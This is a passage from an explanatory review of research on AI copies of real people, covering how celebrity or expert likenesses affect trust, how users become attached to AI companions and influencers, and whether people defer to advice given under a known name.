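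Jackman has had skin cancers removed and has publicly urged people to wear sunscreen. Viewers who know this have a reason unrelated to his films to find him credible on skin cancer, although his experience is as a patient, not a dermatologist. The health experiment is therefore weaker evidence of a halo effect than the customer service ones. It may better reflect how people use commercial copies, since they usually go to Hussey or Koff for the subject each is known for. *Celebrity Digital Humans in Customer Service*, a summary of the project from Dennis's university, Indiana, lists the manipulation of users among its ethical concerns.

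### Do people forgive a famous face?

Yuan and colleagues also found that giving an agent a celebrity's likeness reduced algorithm aversion, the tendency to lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still outperforms a human. The 2023 experiment had found the same effect, regardless of whether AI or a human controlled the agent.

Forgiving a copy's mistakes is a more serious problem than starting with a good impression of it, because mistakes are one of the few ways a user can learn how reliable it is. Suppose a user expects a system to be right 80% of the time, about as firmly as if they had seen it answer 8 out of 10 questions correctly. One wrong answer should lower their estimate to $8/11$, or about 73%. If a famous name makes the same expectation as firm as if they had seen 40 correct answers out of 50, one wrong answer lowers it only to $40/51$, or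 about 78%.

The second user may be rational. If a copy reliably reproduces a careful doctor's judgment, the doctor's record is evidence about the copy, and one mistake shouldn't lower trust much. But Jackman's career isn't evidence about a customer service system. Users who forgave the celebrity version more easily were crediting it with someone else's record in a different line of work.

In *Trust Me If You Can*, Mücksch, Papen and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about errors. They compared a digital human with a point-and-click interface with menus and buttons. Users trusted the digital human more than the interface when it made no mistakes, but its mistakes also damaged their trust more. Mücksch and colleagues suggest that users build trust in a digital human as they would in a person, and that its errors amount to a social failure.

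The two findings are compatible because the comparisons differ. Mücksch and colleagues compared a human-like agent with menus, while the Jackman experiments compared a famous human-like agent with an unknown one. A human likeness may raise expectations and make errors more disappointing, and fame may restore some of the lost goodwill. No one seems to have tested menus, an unknown agent and a famous agent with the same errors in a single experiment, so it isn't clear whether people trust a famous agent more or less than menus after an error.

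### Celebrities, experts and systems that seem intelligent

Most commercial copies are of people known for their expertise, and users may respond to them differently than to a copy of an actor. *How Identity Types and Intelligence Levels of Digital Humans Affect Consumer Purchase* (Qi, Wang and Tang, 2026) compared copies of celebrities, copies of experts and realistic digital humans with no known identity, all recommending products. The study also varied how intelligent the system was. It measured cognitive trust, which rests on judgments of competence and reliability, separately from emotional trust, which is closer to feeling at ease with someone.

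| | Less intelligent system | More intelligent system |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | No significant difference between identities | Expert copy above both the celebrity copy and the unknown digital human |
| Emotional trust | Unknown digital human highest | Expert and celebrity copies above the unknown digital human |

Celebrity copies made recommendations more effective mainly through emotional trust, whereas expert copies worked through both emotional and cognitive trust. This fits source credibility better than a pure halo effect. If any admired person made a system seem competent, the celebrity copy should have gained cognitive trust too. However, Yuan and colleagues found that a celebrity's likeness raised perceived ability, so the evidence is mixed. The results may differ because customer service and shopping advice are different tasks, and the expert version in Qi's study may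 also have made it clearer what fame alone lacks.

One encouraging result is that cognitive trust in the less intelligent system was about the same whoever appeared to be speaking, even an expert. Emotional trust was lower for the known identities than for the unknown one, perhaps because users expected more from someone they recognized and were disappointed. This seems to conflict with the finding that people forgive a celebrity's errors, but a single mistake is easier to excuse than a conversation that is dull throughout.

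The results for the more intelligent system matter more for products such as Delphi and Onix. Current language models write fluent, well-organized answers on almost any topic, so these products' copies of people will usually seem intelligent, which is the condition in which an expert's identity raised cognitive trust. But fluency comes from the underlying model and does not show whether an answer matches the expert's judgment. A fluent answer under a doctor's name may therefore gain trust from both the fluency and the name, even if the doctor contributed nothing to it.

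### One video with two descriptions

Pan's (2025) doctoral thesis at Durham University, *Influencer Marketing Effectiveness*, tested whether it helps if users think a real person is behind the system. The Jackman experiments changed the face, whereas this study changed only what people believed about it. Delphi's ban on fictional personas rests on the assumption that believing in a real person does help. Pan recruited 400 women through Prolific, a site that supplies paid research participants, and showed each of them a livestream clip in which an influencer called Lila promoted a formal handbag.

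One group watched footage of a real woman. The other two watched the same AI-generated video, which reproduced her appearance, expressions and voice. Beforehand, one of these two groups read that they would see the digital twin that Lila, a real influencer, had created to host her streams. The other read that Lila was an AI influencer with no human counterpart. Participants then rated her on scales from 1 to 5.

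| Average rating | Real footage | AI video, real Lila behind it | Same AI video, no human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 3.33 | 3.19 | 2.72 |
| Competence | 3.61 | 3.55 | 3.14 |
| Warmth | 3.88 | 3.48 | 3.16 |
| Willingness to follow, comment, share or recommend | 2.19 | 1.88 | 1.65 |

Believing that a real Lila existed raised credibility by 0.47 points, although the face, voice and sales pitch were the same. The copy was about as credible as the real woman, and the difference was not statistically significant. This second comparison is less informative because the real woman appeared in different footage. Awkwardness in the AI video could have lowered the copy's ratings, while the novelty of a digital twin might have raised them.

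Pan's credibility scale has twelve statements, four each about expertise, trustworthiness and attractiveness, including "I think this influencer is quite pretty." Participants in the two AI groups saw the same face, so if the description changed their answers to that statement, that would be a clear halo effect. But the thesis reports only the combined score. If that score is a simple average and the attractiveness ratings stayed the same, the other eight ratings must have risen by about 0.7 points on average to produce the overall gain.

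Participants had no history with Lila, so the experiment can't show whether trust in a known person carries over to a copy. It comes closer to showing the value of having any real person behind the system. Participants were also told that Lila had created her digital twin herself, which hinted that she approved of it. A fan of a real influencer might react more strongly than these participants did, or might resent being offered a substitute.

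#### Who dropped out of the comparison

A larger problem is that Pan probably excluded a greater share of one group than of the others. After an attention check left 386 valid responses, Pan asked participants whether they had seen a human, a copy of a real person or a wholly artificial influencer, and removed everyone who answered incorrectly. That left 283 people, with 104 in the human group, 104 in the copy group and 75 in the wholly artificial group. Random assignment would have produced groups of roughly 129, so the wholly artificial group probably lost about four in ten members, compared with one in five in each of the others.

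Random assignment makes groups comparable, and uneven exclusions can undo this. Many people in the wholly artificial group may have found the video so lifelike that they assumed a real woman was behind it. If they also found Lila credible, removing them would have lowered the group's average and exaggerated the gap. Suppose 54 people were missing from that group and would have given the same average credibility rating as the copy group. The group's average would then have been

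$$\frac{75 \times 2.72 + 54 \times 3.19}{129} \approx 2.92$$

and the gap would have shrunk from 0.47 to 0.27. The excluded participants might equally have been people who paid little attention and had no strong opinion of Lila. The example shows only how much the result could depend on them.

Pan's second experiment largely resolves this worry. It had 365 participants, men and women, and used livestreams for sunglasses or headphones. The instructions repeated just before the video whether Lila was a copy or wholly artificial, and this time the check on participants' beliefs removed only 18 people. The final sample was 332. Participants again rated the copy as more credible, at 2.73 against 2.30 for sunglasses and 2.71 against 2.47 for headphones. The test statistic implies an overall difference of nearly 0.4 standard deviations, which is modest but hard to attribute to chance.

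In the second experiment, the copy scored slightly higher on warmth and competence, but the differences were no longer significant. The exclusions may have inflated the first experiment's results, or the effect may be stronger among women watching someone sell a handbag. Of the three advantages, only credibility appeared clearly in both experiments. The copy also scored somewhat higher on the parasocial scale, which belongs with the evidence on attachment.

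#### More credible, but no more persuasive

In the first experiment, the copy's higher credibility didn't significantly increase engagement, meaning participants' willingness to follow Lila or to comment on, share or recommend her content. The difference was 0.24 points (p = 0.20), which corresponds to a 95% range of roughly −0.13 to 0.61. This is compatible with no effect, but also with one as large as the effect on credibility. Average scores were also close to the bottom of the scale. Most participants had little interest in following Lila however she was described, which left little room for a difference to appear.

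The second experiment had more participants and still found no overall effect of the description on engagement, purchase intention or the wish to keep watching. Together, the experiments support half of what Delphi says about real people. Users found a system more credible when they thought a real person was behind it, but there was no clear sign that they engaged with it more.

Participants said they would bid an average of £24.13 for the headphones after watching the wholly artificial Lila and £15.78 after watching the copy, even though they rated the copy as more credible. Participants could name any price, so a few very large answers may have distorted the £8 gap. Pan found a significant interaction between the type of influencer and the product, but no overall difference between the influencers. Pan's explanation is that a fully artificial presenter suits a technological product and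 a copy of a person suits fashion. Ratings of how authentic and absorbing the livestream felt followed this pattern, though the differences were small.

A copy that seems more credible won't necessarily sell more, and a less credible one may sell better when it suits the product. Measuring only credibility would not have shown this.

### From credibility to reliance

Marketing researchers have studied the link between credibility and buying for much longer in human influencers. *Influencer marketing effectiveness* (Pan, Blut and colleagues, 2024), the published version of another part of the thesis, combined 1,531 effects from 251 papers. It separated outcomes that involve a transaction, such as purchases and sales, from those that don't, such as attitudes, engagement and purchase intention. The characteristics of posts, followers and influencers affected these outcomes partly through source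 credibility and partly through persuasion knowledge, which is people's understanding of why and how someone is trying to persuade them. Followers who think an influencer is mainly after money tend to find them less credible.

Identifying with an influencer and their community had the strongest effect on attitudes and engagement. Purchase intention depended more on whether posts were informative and enjoyable, and actual purchases depended most on how much the influencer communicated with followers. A researcher who measured only attitudes would therefore learn more about the effect of belonging to a community than about what leads people to buy.

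That last result could matter for AI copies, because a copy can reply to every follower at any hour, while a human influencer can reply to only a few. If replies lead to purchases, a copy might sell a lot without being especially credible. Nobody has tested this, and followers may value an influencer's reply partly because the influencer took the time to write it. The meta-analysis covers human influencers, and according to the thesis, research comparing them with virtual ones was lacking.

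Greater fame doesn't reliably mean greater influence either. Moji Barari, Eisend and Pratap Jain (2025), in *A Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers*, combined 571 effects from 135 experiments and found that influencers were more effective than celebrities. Influencers' effects came through both credibility and attractiveness, which suggests that the two aren't rival explanations. Small and medium-sized influencers increased engagement more, while larger ones increased purchase intention more. The Jackman results may therefore be a poor predictor of how people respond to a copy of someone like Rachitsky, whose audience is far smaller but came to him for advice on a particular subject.

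A real celebrity can change what people do. Hoffman and Tan (2015) report that colorectal cancer screenings by 400 endoscopists rose by 21% in the month after the journalist Katie Couric had a colonoscopy on American television in 2000. Because this figure counts medical procedures, it is stronger evidence of action than any rating of a digital Jackman. But viewers watched Couric have the procedure herself. A digital copy cannot have the skin check it recommends, which may or may not matter to viewers.

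There is no comparable figure for an AI copy. This partly reflects a wider pattern in the field. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) note that studies of automated agents sometimes measure behavior, such as choosing an agent, but mostly measure the responses that precede it, such as trust. It is easy to report an intention to get a skin check, but getting one means making an appointment and turning up, and people often fail to do things they sincerely intended to do.

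Users of an AI copy need to know whether their reliance on it is well placed. Even sales figures would not show this, because there is no correct answer to whether someone should buy a handbag. To test it, researchers would have to give people advice that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and change only the adviser's identity.

In the first section's example of calibrated reliance, a famous name led a user to follow 12 more right answers and 3 more wrong ones. The name leaves the user worse off if following a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as following a right one does good. The user's trust ratings would probably go up whether or not the user was worse off, and they might also go up if the name led the user to follow more right answers and no more wrong ones.

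## Does attachment to a person carry over to an AI copy?

People may listen to an AI copy because they are fond of the named person, whatever they think of its advice. Someone who has watched Matthew Hussey's videos for years may feel he is something like a friend, and this parasocial attachment could carry over to Matthew AI. The viewer could also become attached to the copy by talking to it, as people do with chatbots that don't imitate anyone. Either kind of attachment could make the viewer a loyal subscriber. But if the attachment to Hussey carries over, the copy has influence from the first conversation, while an invented character would have to build it up. If the attachment comes mainly from conversation, Hussey's name helps attract subscribers but does less to keep them.

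An experiment could separate carry-over from new attachment by having fans and non-fans talk to either the copy or the same model under an invented name. Suppose fans rate their closeness to the copy at 60 out of 100 and to the invented character at 45, while non-fans give 40 and 35. Hussey's identity then adds 15 points among fans and 5 among non-fans, so the fans' history with him accounts for the 10-point difference. Fans also rate the invented character 10 points higher than non-fans do, perhaps because fans bond more easily, so comparing the two groups on the copy alone would overstate the effect of that history as 20 points.

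No experiment seems to have tested whether attachment to a person carries over to an AI copy of them. Most of the evidence comes from strangers' reactions to invented influencers and from users of companion apps, whose characters are also mostly invented.

### Do viewers bond less with an artificial influencer?

Media researchers distinguish parasocial interaction, a viewer's response to a media figure during an encounter, from a parasocial relationship, which lasts between encounters. In *Parasocial interactions with real and virtual influencers*, Stein, Breves and Anders (2022) measured parasocial interaction. They showed 179 people, mostly university students, a three-minute clip of a streamer in a witch costume playing the horror game *Resident Evil 8*. About half saw MeghanYeah, who appears as herself, and the rest saw CodeMiko, a realistic digital character that mirrors the movements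 of the streamer Youna Kang.

Stein and colleagues expected viewers to respond more strongly to the human, MeghanYeah, but average scores on a 5-point scale were 3.00 for MeghanYeah and 3.09 for CodeMiko. The 95% range for the difference runs from 0.07 points in MeghanYeah's favor to 0.25 in CodeMiko's, so a substantial human advantage is unlikely. Viewers did enjoy MeghanYeah's clip more, rating it 3.10 against 2.69 for CodeMiko's.

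The similar averages may hide opposing effects. Viewers thought CodeMiko had less of a human mind and was less like themselves, and both perceptions were associated with a weaker response. Once the researchers accounted for these and two other perceptions, CodeMiko had an advantage of 0.26 points. They suspect this advantage came from novelty, which would wear off. This breakdown is more speculative than the overall result, because the study didn't randomly assign viewers' perceptions and the two clips differed in small ways. CodeMiko also had a human performer's humor and timing, which a language model would have to produce on its own.

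MediaCat's *Study* describes a longer experiment by researchers in the Netherlands. For a month, 185 young women saw a daily post or story from either a human or an "AI" influencer. The profiles were identical except that the researchers put the AI influencer's photos through a cartoon-style Snapchat filter and added hashtags such as #virtualinfluencer. Participants answered questions about the relationship five times, and it developed through similar stages in both groups, from first impressions to making the influencer part of one's identity. When the researchers told participants at the end that they had seen the last post, the two groups reported similar distress at this "parasocial breakup."

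This is a fairer comparison than one between two different streamers, although an experiment of this size could miss a modest difference. It suggests that people can start to bond with a figure they know is artificial. But the participants had no earlier bond to carry over. Neither did those in Pan's experiment, who scored somewhat higher on a parasocial scale when they thought there was a real Lila behind the AI video.

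### What happens when fans get a substitute

Attachment can spread from a person to something associated with them. In two experiments with real brands (199 and 297 people), a human influencer's endorsement increased online engagement with the brand, mainly because people's attachment to the influencer extended to the brand. Endorsements by "metahumans," realistic AI-generated people, could also increase engagement. A good fit between influencer and brand strengthened this transfer only when the influencer was human.

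An AI copy fits the person it is named after more closely than any brand could, so these results give some reason to expect attachment to carry over. However, unlike a brand, a copy often takes the influencer's place, and a fan may want the real person instead.

allkpop's *Will Fans embrace AI-Generated K-pop Fan Calls?* (2024) describes a backlash in December 2024 among some fans of the K-pop group ATEEZ. They saw an announcement of a chance to win a call with the group, then read the details and were frustrated to learn that the call would be with AI versions of the members. These fans were presumably more attached to ATEEZ than the average person, which may have made the substitution more disappointing.

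HanCinema's *New Service Provides AI-generated Celebrity Phone Calls* reports that about four million people signed up in advance for UNIVERSE, a K-pop service costing seven dollars a month. The subscription included one "private call," in which a somewhat stiff AI version of a star such as Cha Eun-woo offered up to 28 seconds of encouragement. Fans seem to have liked the service as a whole, but the sign-ups don't show that four million people wanted to hear from an AI, because the platform hadn't clearly explained what the calls were.

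One explanation for the difference is that the ATEEZ fans had briefly expected the members themselves. Fans may think less of a copy if they first believed it was the real person than if they knew from the start that it was artificial. Neither report measured how attached the fans were, though, and people who complain online may not be typical. Wohn, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fans' Attitudes Toward AI-generated Fan Content About Their Favorite Musician*, did ask 200 people about their bond with a musician, but the AI products in their survey were fan art and song covers, which can't respond to fans.

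### How conversation creates its own attachment

*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play on the chatbot platform Character.AI, argues that a bond with a chatbot could be stronger than one with a celebrity on a screen because the chatbot can answer back, and replies that adapt to the user can create an "illusion of reciprocity." *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes how the bond can grow. Users feel that the chatbot doesn't judge them and get encouraging replies, so they tell it more about themselves, which brings them closer to it.

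People can become attached to an AI character without believing that a person is present. *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (2025) reports that fans of Neuro-sama, an AI character who streams to a large audience, know she is software but still describe her as a friend or a daughter. Some think it helps that she is software, because it makes her more consistent than a human performer could be. These people were already fans, so their accounts show that such attachment is possible but not how common it is.

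People probably still become attached more easily to a copy that seems human. *It's her! Investigating relationship development with social AI chatbots* surveyed 598 chatbot users from 64 countries and found that those who saw their chatbot as more human-like were more attached to it. Human-likeness here included seeming authentic and giving a sense of company. Attachment could also make a chatbot seem more human, so it is uncertain which causes which. If human-likeness does cause attachment, a real person's voice, stories and habits of speech might help people become attached to a copy even if they had never heard of that person.

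#### Making the same model warmer or colder

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of cause and effect. The researchers found a direction in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They added or subtracted this direction (a steering vector) to make five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences of their own, and showed interest in the user.

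In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one version of the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or government policy. Another 1,506 people talked to the model only once. It had no famous name and wasn't a companion app.

| Rating out of 100 | Warmer versions compared with colder ones | Personal topics compared with policy |
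|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | – |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |

Warmth increased attachment, which peaked with moderately warm versions, but it didn't make the model seem more helpful. The warmer versions' lead in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth, but sadness at parting increased over the month, and did so faster with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a gap between liking and wanting, in which people enjoy something less but want it at least as much.

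Personal topics had a larger effect on reliance than warmth did, even though people found those conversations less helpful. This could matter for AI copies of relationship coaches or dietitians, whose users mostly ask about their own lives. But the measure of reliance combined acting on the model's advice with wanting to discuss problems with it, and people who have just debated government policy have less advice to act on. The 8.6-point effect therefore probably overstates how much intimacy by itself makes people follow advice.

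These findings should apply fairly well to AI copies, because a copy's warmth comes from its underlying model and its instructions. If a warm, unnamed Llama model can make people sad to say goodbye, a warm Matthew AI probably can too. The trial can't show whether Hussey's name would add to the effect or keep the appeal from fading.

#### Does a voice make people more dependent?

Many copies have a cloned voice, which might strengthen attachment. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation.

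People who used the expressive voice talked to the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people who used text. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than the text group. But the voices led people to talk for longer, and longer use went with more dependence, so the adjusted comparison leaves out any dependence that voice creates by keeping people talking. The advantages of voice also shrank or disappeared among heavier users.

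In the trial, heavier users of ChatGPT were lonelier at the end and spent less time with other people. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made the average participant more or less lonely. In an exploratory analysis, people who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it. A famous name that raises trust might therefore raise dependence, but trust and dependence could equally both result from having enjoyed the month with the chatbot.

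The trial used ChatGPT's stock voices, which belonged to nobody the participants knew, so it provides little evidence about how people respond to hearing a favorite singer or a late father.

### Comfort, loneliness and spending

AI companions can comfort people, at least for a while. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, talking to one relieved loneliness more than journaling, watching YouTube or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another comparison, texting a randomly chosen human peer every day helped more than texting a companion, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. College students who used a wellness companion for six weeks reported greater well-being than students who did not get it.

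Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, found no discernible improvement in psychological or social health after four weeks. A conversation may make someone feel better that evening without changing how lonely they are a month later. The kind of companion could also matter, since the college app was designed for wellness.

The evidence over longer periods is less encouraging but also weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had talked to chatbots most intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them, and later shared more about themselves with the chatbots and used them more for companionship. Continued heavy engagement was associated with lower well-being, mainly because heavier users spent less time with people in person.

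The association is small. An increase of one standard deviation in how intensively people used chatbots went with a fall of 0.17 standard deviations in time spent with others. An increase of one standard deviation in time with others went with a rise of about 0.14 standard deviations in well-being. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.02 standard deviations in well-being through less time with others. The second survey also measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so some users may have turned to chatbots after losing touch with friends.

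Unlike an invented companion, a copy can give people some access to someone they could never reach, and it can let them rehearse a conversation with a specific person, as Circle's employees can with the Allaire bot. But rehearsal depends on how closely the copy matches the person, and attachment may make a user less inclined to question the match.

Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, accuse companion apps of exploiting loneliness and turning intimacy into a commodity. People who feel close to a character may also be easier to sell to. Shaji, Mrad and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Parasocial Relationship Theory*, found that people with stronger parasocial relationships with virtual influencers were more inclined to buy. Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers* reports a similar link between feeling connected to an AI influencer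 and intending to buy what it promotes.

Both findings concern invented influencers and what people said they would buy, but they may still apply to copies. For example, if Mark Hyman's AI copy suggests his own testing company, a user who feels close to him might take the suggestion as a tip from a friend.

### When the companion changes

In February 2023 the company behind Replika, an app that lets people create an AI friend or partner, removed erotic role-play without telling users. Negative posts in Replika's Reddit communities rose from about 23 a day to 141. The communities also became much busier, so the negative share of posts rose less sharply, from about 25% to 38%. Many users thought they had lost the companion itself. Of 100 posts that software had classified as sad, 40 described this loss.

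Companion users who only imagined an update gave similar answers. They rated how much they would mourn at 8 out of 100 if nothing changed and at 51 if the companion turned cold, or 39 if it turned cold but they could go back to the old version. Other users expected to mourn even when the update made the companion more capable. They imagined that it could talk to thousands of people at once and be in love with hundreds of them, and rated their mourning at 40 on average, against 14 for no change.

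Fans of a celebrity might mind this last change less, because they have always shared the celebrity with an audience. But many AI copies remember earlier conversations and reply to each user personally, which may make the relationship feel exclusive in a way that listening to a podcast doesn't.

*What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?* summarizes research at the MIT Media Lab on posts from five companion communities. Distress depended less on the technical change than on how users understood it. Many thought of the companion as separate from the company and its model, so they could believe it still existed but the platform had trapped or censored it.

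Feelings about an AI copy could also carry back to the real person. If a new underlying model made Matthew AI blunter, for example, a subscriber could blame the platform or decide that Hussey has lost interest in his audience.

Updates could also help researchers tell whether users are attached to the person or to the copy. An invented companion has no original except the version the user first met, but an update to a copy can make it more like the named person and less like what users are used to. Users who welcome the change are probably attached mainly to the person, while those who ask for the old version back have probably become attached to the copy.

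### CarynAI and celebrity characters

CarynAI was an early attempt to sell an AI copy of a person as a companion. The start-up Forever Voices launched it in 2023 as a virtual girlfriend with the voice of the influencer Caryn Marjorie, and charged a dollar a minute. According to Dazed, the company also made a chatbot of the streamer Amouranth. CarynAI has since closed.

Fans paid for CarynAI, which is better evidence of interest than a survey answer. But the sales can't show how much of the appeal came from Marjorie, because Forever Voices did not offer the same AI girlfriend under an invented name at the same price.

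In September 2023, Meta launched AI characters that had the faces of celebrities such as Tom Brady and Snoop Dogg but different names and roles. Snoop Dogg's face, for example, belonged to a "Dungeon Master" who ran text adventures, so fans had little reason to think they were getting Snoop Dogg's views. *Social Media Clones* (2025) says that the characters attracted both curiosity and criticism. Meta dropped them the following year. Companies abandon products for many reasons, so this is only weak evidence that a face alone doesn't carry much attachment with it.

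Users make many of the characters on Character.AI, so a chatbot with a celebrity's name may involve no one who has ever met the celebrity. A user who believes the celebrity approved it would then be wrong. Zhang and colleagues studied users of a platform whose characters include fictional figures, mentors and romantic partners, and did not separate real identities from invented ones. Their finding that heavy use tends to continue probably applies to celebrity characters too, because the conversations work the same way. But the study can't show whether people who already loved a celebrity use that celebrity's character more or find it harder to stop.

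Teenagers are a particular concern because they may have strong attachments to celebrities and little experience of relationships or advertising. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which classifies the risks of AI companionship, cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit filed in Florida in October 2024. The plaintiff alleged that a Character.AI chatbot contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The chatbot was based on a fictional character from *Game of Thrones*, whom viewers can know and love before they open the app. One case can't establish how often such harm occurs or whether familiarity with the character played any part in it.

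### Copies of dead relatives

Some start-ups use a dead person's emails, photos and voice recordings to build a copy for family and friends. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* describes the work of Jack Manning, a doctoral candidate at the University of Colorado Boulder. Manning's sister died more than ten years ago, and his family spent years raising money for a project in her honor. He wondered whether technology could make it easier to create a fitting memorial.

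A relative knew the user and usually loved them in return, so the bond isn't parasocial. It is also far stronger than anything a three-minute clip could produce, so experiments with unfamiliar influencers provide very little evidence about whether it carries over. A grieving daughter might find a copy of her father comforting from the first sentence. Or she might find it unbearable because she wanted him and it reminds her that he is gone, much as the ATEEZ fans found their substitute disappointing.

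A daughter using an AI copy of her father can judge it better in some respects than a fan can judge a copy of a celebrity. She knows her father's jokes and the family's history, and she would notice if the copy got her brother's name wrong. But she can't check what he would have said about her divorce or her new job, and those may be the questions she most wants to ask. If the copy imitates his voice well, its guesses could feel to her like his approval.

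A copy could also let her say things she never said while he was alive, which may help even if the replies aren't faithful. There is little evidence on how often this helps people grieve and how often it keeps them from moving on. The Replika users' reactions suggest that if the company changes the model or closes, she could feel that she has lost her father a second time. Being able to go back to an earlier version would probably soften that loss without removing it.

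## Do people defer to advice given under a known name?

No one seems to have measured how often people defer to AI copies, in the sense of adopting a copy's advice because they think it is the real person's. A daughter who hears advice about her divorce in her late father's voice may find it comforting and still ignore it. In studies of copies of real people, employees judged answers from their chief executive and families discussed a dead adviser's copies online. In another study, managers and workers imagined copies of managers. The experiments that recorded decisions used unnamed chatbots. Together, these studies suggest that a known name can attract people who need advice and make the advice awkward to reject, but they don't show how much the name adds to the influence a fluent chatbot already has.

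### How researchers measure deference

Lennybot has 100 conversations a day, which suggests that people want to hear from it, but that figure doesn't measure whether they follow its advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people choose among unnamed AI advisers for everyday dilemmas. Participants chose no adviser 12% of the time when they would only consult it, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf.

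To measure influence, researchers usually ask for an answer before the advice and again after it. For numerical estimates, they can then calculate the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a founder plans to charge \$40 for a product, a pricing expert's AI copy recommends \$60, and the founder settles on \$55. The weight of advice is $(55 - 40)/(60 - 40) = 0.75$, so the founder moved three-quarters of the way to the recommendation. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. If similar founders gave the same recommendation an average weight of 0.5 when it came without the expert's name, the extra 0.25 would be deference to the name.

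Giving advice more weight doesn't always improve the decision. If the best price is \$50, the founder's first idea and the copy's recommendation are both \$10 off, in opposite directions. A weight of 0.5 would produce the right price, while a weight of 1 would still leave the founder \$10 off.

People generally give advice too little weight. According to *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), one explanation is that people know their own reasons better than an adviser's. A familiar name might weaken this tendency, because someone who has heard 200 episodes of a podcast may feel they know how the host thinks. Some extra deference to an AI copy of the host could then improve decisions, if the copy's advice is good.

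When a question has only a few possible answers, researchers can have people answer it, show them the adviser's answer, and count how many of those who disagreed switch to it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) explains that people who see a question and a chatbot's advice together have less incentive to think about the question, which can make over-reliance look artificially high. But many users of commercial copies probably ask before they have formed an opinion, so an experiment that collects a first answer may underestimate how much they defer.

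### Could Zapier's employees recognize their chief executive?

In *The Wade Test*, Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand (2024) tested whether employees could tell their chief executive's answers from a chatbot's imitations. The test took place at Zapier, an American software company with more than 700 employees, and was named after its chief executive, Wade Foster. According to Harvard Business Review's *Why CEOs Should Think Twice Before Using AI to Write Messages* (2025), the researchers trained the "Wade Bot" on Foster's emails, Slack messages and public statements, then collected questions from 105 employees for both Foster and the bot to answer.

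Employees correctly identified the AI answers 59% of the time, against 50% for random guessing. Experience with Foster helped only a little. Employees who had worked at Zapier for at least three years were right 62% of the time, compared with 58% for newer employees.

Employees also rated an answer as less helpful when they believed AI had written it, even if Foster had. They may have thought less of AI, or they may have found the answer vague and unhelpful and therefore guessed that it came from the bot.

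A second study separated these explanations by labeling the answers. The researchers showed 218 people in the United States answers from company earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. Some answers were real, while others came from an AI tool that imitated the executives. Participants rated answers labeled as AI less helpful, whether or not AI had written them. Since the labels did not depend on the quality of the answers, the belief about their source must have lowered the ratings. However, the participants had no relationship with the executives and weren't deciding whether to act on the answers.

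The researchers found a penalty for answers that people thought Foster hadn't written. But they didn't compare an answer from "the Wade Bot" with the same answer from an ordinary chatbot, so the results don't show how much an openly artificial answer gains when people think Foster has approved it or would agree with it. That gain could be large despite the penalty.

Foster told Harvard Business Review that none of the bot's answers made him think "That's not me!" but that some made him think "I kind of disagree." He could often trace an answer to something he had written, but the bot had lost the context. He noticed this because the bot was imitating him, and he suspected that other people might not. An employee who followed one of those answers out of respect for Foster would have been deferring to an opinion Foster doesn't hold.

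Zapier was discussing whether employees could consult the bot to learn how Foster would feel about a situation. Foster thought it might be a better sounding board than he was, because it is patient and never still angry from a previous meeting. He also thought it would need disclaimers so that employees didn't treat its answers as his orders.

### Who checks a dead expert's advice?

Users of a dead expert's copy can't check its advice with the expert, as Zapier's employees can with Foster. In *His Name, Their Judgment*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) studied copies of Zhang Xuefeng, who advised Chinese families on which universities and subjects to choose after the national entrance exam. Soon after he died on March 24, 2026, independent developers used his books, interviews and speeches to make unofficial copies that families could consult during that year's admissions season.

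Shi and DiFranzo searched the social platform Xiaohongshu in September 2026 and read the 115 posts they found directly about the copies, along with more than 900 comments. The posts show how people described, sold and argued about the copies, but not how many families followed the copies' advice or whether those families made better choices.

#### A family that did its own research

The most detailed account came from someone helping a younger sibling apply to university. Their family knew little about admissions and had few contacts in relevant industries. The older sibling bought the current year's admissions plans and three years of past records, nearly 600 scanned pages in all. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, extracted details such as tuition and previous admission scores. The older sibling used Codex with a copy of Zhang and another admissions tool to list possible programs.

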